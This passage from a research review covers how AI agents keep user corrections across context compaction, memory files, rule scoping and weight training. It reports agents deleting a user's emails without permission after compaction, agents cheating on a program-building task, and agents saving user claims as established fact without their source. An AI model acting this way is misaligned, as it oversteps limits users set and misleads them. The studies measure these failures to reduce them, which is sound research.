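Zhou and colleagues then tested whether agents could learn rules from corrections and apply them to different tasks. Three simulated users corrected the agents on a first set of tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows how often a reply or file broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem did best among the alternative memory systems.

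| Violations on new tasks (%) | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 74 | 50 | 35 |
| Office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 82 | 56 | 39 |
| Office-style tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 88 | 85 | 69 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 57 | 37 | 14 | 14 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
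| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 33 | 17 | 15 |

Checking reduced violations by 15 or 16 points on the first benchmark, ClawArena, but by at most 3 in travel planning, where clearly written rules accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The systems completed their tasks about equally well, with TellOnce scoring within 1.6 points of the best alternative in every setting.

The results varied a lot between the three simulated users, and real users may correct agents less consistently. TellOnce also makes extra model calls to learn, select and check rules, and Zhou and colleagues didn't give the other systems the same amount of computation. Even with checks, more than a third of the replies on ClawArena broke at least one preference.

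### When software summarises the session

Coding agents that work for hours eventually fill their context. Most then replace the session's text with a model-written summary and continue from that. This process, known as *compaction*, can lose a correction if the summary leaves it out.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after a widely reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails despite being told to confirm first. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when it received a message to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions.

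Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost it (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it (8 per cent). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some of the summaries now described the task as deleting emails.

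The team also planted 15 kinds of standing instruction in long contexts, most about 100,000 tokens long. On average, the summaries and other shortened versions preserved only 17 per cent of these instructions. Summaries kept more when the context was shorter, when the instruction came near the end, or when the user had called it important. With one prompt, calling the instruction important raised retention from 9 to 22 per cent. Rules about how to do a task survived least often.

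#### Losses in stronger models

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in frontier models. Agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

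The average number of missing rules also rose, from 0.9 after the first compaction to 1.9 by the tenth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a missing rule rarely returns. The rise may be somewhat exaggerated, because the GPT models compacted often and so probably account for a larger share of the later summaries.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries preserved 81 per cent of the users' 269 requirements, far more than the 17 per cent in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Their instructions had been inserted into contexts they had little to do with, and mostly weaker models wrote the summaries. But the losses in real sessions were uneven:

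| Type of requirement | Lost in the next summary (%) |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6 |
| How to work | 36 |
| What to leave alone | 37 |

An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but the files don't show that the user wanted to approve each change or had ruled out a new library. Corrections to procedure are therefore the most likely to be lost in compaction. Salle and colleagues found that the timing of compaction hardly affected task scores for the two models with the largest contexts that compacted regularly. They checked what the summaries contained but didn't test whether losing a rule led agents to break it. On the program-building task, agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

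#### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most effective remedy is to keep rules in a list separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any standing instructions to a list, and attach the list to each summary. The list preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions. On questions with two options, where guessing would score 50 per cent, compliance rose from 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. The small model took at most 13 seconds to read a context of 100,000 tokens. Such a list would also have to drop rules that the user withdraws, or the model would relapse into following them.

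Another option is to summarise less. Bui estimates that tool results, such as file contents and test output, take up 70 to 80 per cent of a coding agent's context. OpenDev therefore shortens old results first and summarises the conversation only when the context is 99 per cent full. It also saves the full history to a file and gives the agent the location. The agent can then recover missing text, but *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that it has little reason to look if it doesn't know what the software removed. The same paper warns that a summary restates the session in a new voice, which can make a tentative point look settled.

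### Notes that outlast the conversation

Many agents write notes to themselves in files that they read at the start of later sessions. A date rule in such a file carries over to every new session without the user repeating it, but so does any mistake in the file.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what happens when users tell agents something doubtful. In one conversation, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends "Sentimental Archiving", a method of keeping everything. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client. The agent has noted the user's preference, so it tells the client to catalogue every item.

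Across 16 models and two agent programs, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it and 36 per cent when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so some of this difference could reflect which claims they were more likely to accept anyway. But the difference was still 28 percentage points between runs of the same task. In 39 per cent of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance as an established fact or a reusable procedure. In 25 per cent, it left out that the claim came from the user.

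The team then tried to undo the damage with one model, MiniMax-M3. The table covers later questions on the same subject as the claim.

| Later answers that rely on the claim (%) | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Agent told to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

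Taking the claim back in conversation helped least, because the note could remain after that conversation ended. These averages include the many runs in which the agent had saved nothing, so they understate the difference for runs with a note. But even after two requests for an edit, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the files. A user who wants to be sure the claim is gone can open the file.

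Telling the agent to distrust all its notes worked best, but it might also make the agent rely less on useful preferences, such as a note about date formats, and Mao and colleagues didn't measure that effect. Keeping the claim out of the notes avoids this problem. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saving by about two fifths and brought reliance on the claim down to about the level of runs with no saved note.

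Conventions can become outdated in the same way. If a user switches back to American dates in conversation and the file still specifies day-first dates, the next session will start with the old rule. *Always-On Agents* (Ding et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on revising or revoking it.

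### How far a correction should reach

Once a correction can outlast the conversation, somebody has to decide where it applies. A user who says "put the day first" about a date might mean one itinerary, everything they write for a British client, or all their documents. If the model applies the rule too narrowly, the user has to repeat it, and if it applies the rule too widely, it changes things the user was happy with.

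TellOnce takes the scope from the user's own words. It first looks at the message alone for signs of a lasting correction, and then at the recent conversation to see what the message refers to. Three examples show the distinctions it makes:

- "Refactor this file" is a request and creates no rule.
- "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary restriction.
- "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project.

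TellOnce keeps a stored preference for short answers if the user later says "be detailed this time", but replaces it if the user says "from now on, be more detailed". It keeps an exception attached to its rule, so "put the day first, except in file names" wouldn't become two contradictory rules. When the scope of a correction remains unclear, TellOnce stores nothing. The user may then have to repeat the correction, but that is usually less of a nuisance than a rule applied in the wrong place.

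Agents without such limits do apply memories in the wrong places. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term *cross-domain leakage* for cases where a memory from one area of life improperly influences an answer about another. Mao and colleagues included tasks in which the later questions came from a different domain than the claim. Answers to these questions relied on the claim in 43 per cent of runs with a saved note and 18 per cent without one.

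Sorting memories by domain reduces the leakage in almost all the models that *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested. It works best when both the memory and the question clearly belong to one domain. In one failure, the system filed a friend's stroke under the user's own health. In another, a model used the user's ruthless approach to evicting tenants when answering a question about a church charity. A convention such as a date format is hard to sort by domain, because the user may want it in every domain or only for certain readers.

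### Training the correction into the weights

Storing a correction in the weights avoids the problems of a crowded context but makes it harder to control where the correction applies. *RLVF* (2024) found that when existing methods trained a model on verbal feedback, the better the model followed the feedback where it was relevant, the more its answers also changed where the feedback wasn't relevant. The paper's new method, C3PO, greatly reduced this spillover and only slightly weakened the intended change.

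Training a separate *adapter* for each lesson gives more control. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software can load or remove while the original weights stay fixed. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done and trains an adapter on them. For Qwen3.6-27B, each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes and trains in about a minute and a half on a powerful graphics processor. When a new task resembles an old one, the software loads the matching adapter.

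On GAIA, a set of research tasks for assistants, this method raised the success rate from 39 to 56 per cent. Some of that gain came from retrying, since giving the unchanged agent three attempts raised its success rate by 11 points. But lessons stored in the weights did 10 points better than the same lessons placed in the context. The agent did worse with the wrong adapter than with none, so choosing the adapter is a new source of error. The method also requires access to the weights and a clear signal that the agent has failed. For a simple correction such as a date format, adding a line to a file takes much less work.

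#### Training models to use feedback

Developers can also train a model to respond better to corrections in general. Klissarov et al. and Cook et al. do this by taking the teacher and student dialogues described earlier and rewarding the student only if it eventually reaches the right answer. This training changes the weights in advance, so the model adapts better in later conversations without further weight changes.

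Klissarov and colleagues compared training on dialogues with feedback to ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. Both improved the first attempts of Gemma 3 12B by about the same amount, but only the model trained on dialogues increased its lead with each round of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on maths dialogues, almost caught up with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard maths problems, and also improved on coding and puzzles. Models without this training tended to repeat their first answer. Trained models did so less, as they must if they are to follow a user's correction.

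Cook and colleagues found that rewarding the student during live dialogues worked much better than fine-tuning it on recordings of successful ones. The trained models also did better when a user revealed a task over several messages, because they answered less often before they had all the details. Many of the losses that Chen and colleagues measured occurred in conversations like these.

Feedback quality seems to matter. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports little benefit when the feedback is simple. A model told only that its answer is wrong has to find the error itself, while a teacher who knows the solution can point it out.

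Neither Google DeepMind team trained models on conventions. More targeted training can help with those, but symbol tuning and the training that reduced relapse in StateWise both had side effects on how models followed other instructions. A student trained only on dialogues with an informed teacher gets no practice in rejecting false corrections, and could become more willing to accept them. To prevent this, developers could include teachers who are sometimes wrong and reward the student for keeping a correct answer.
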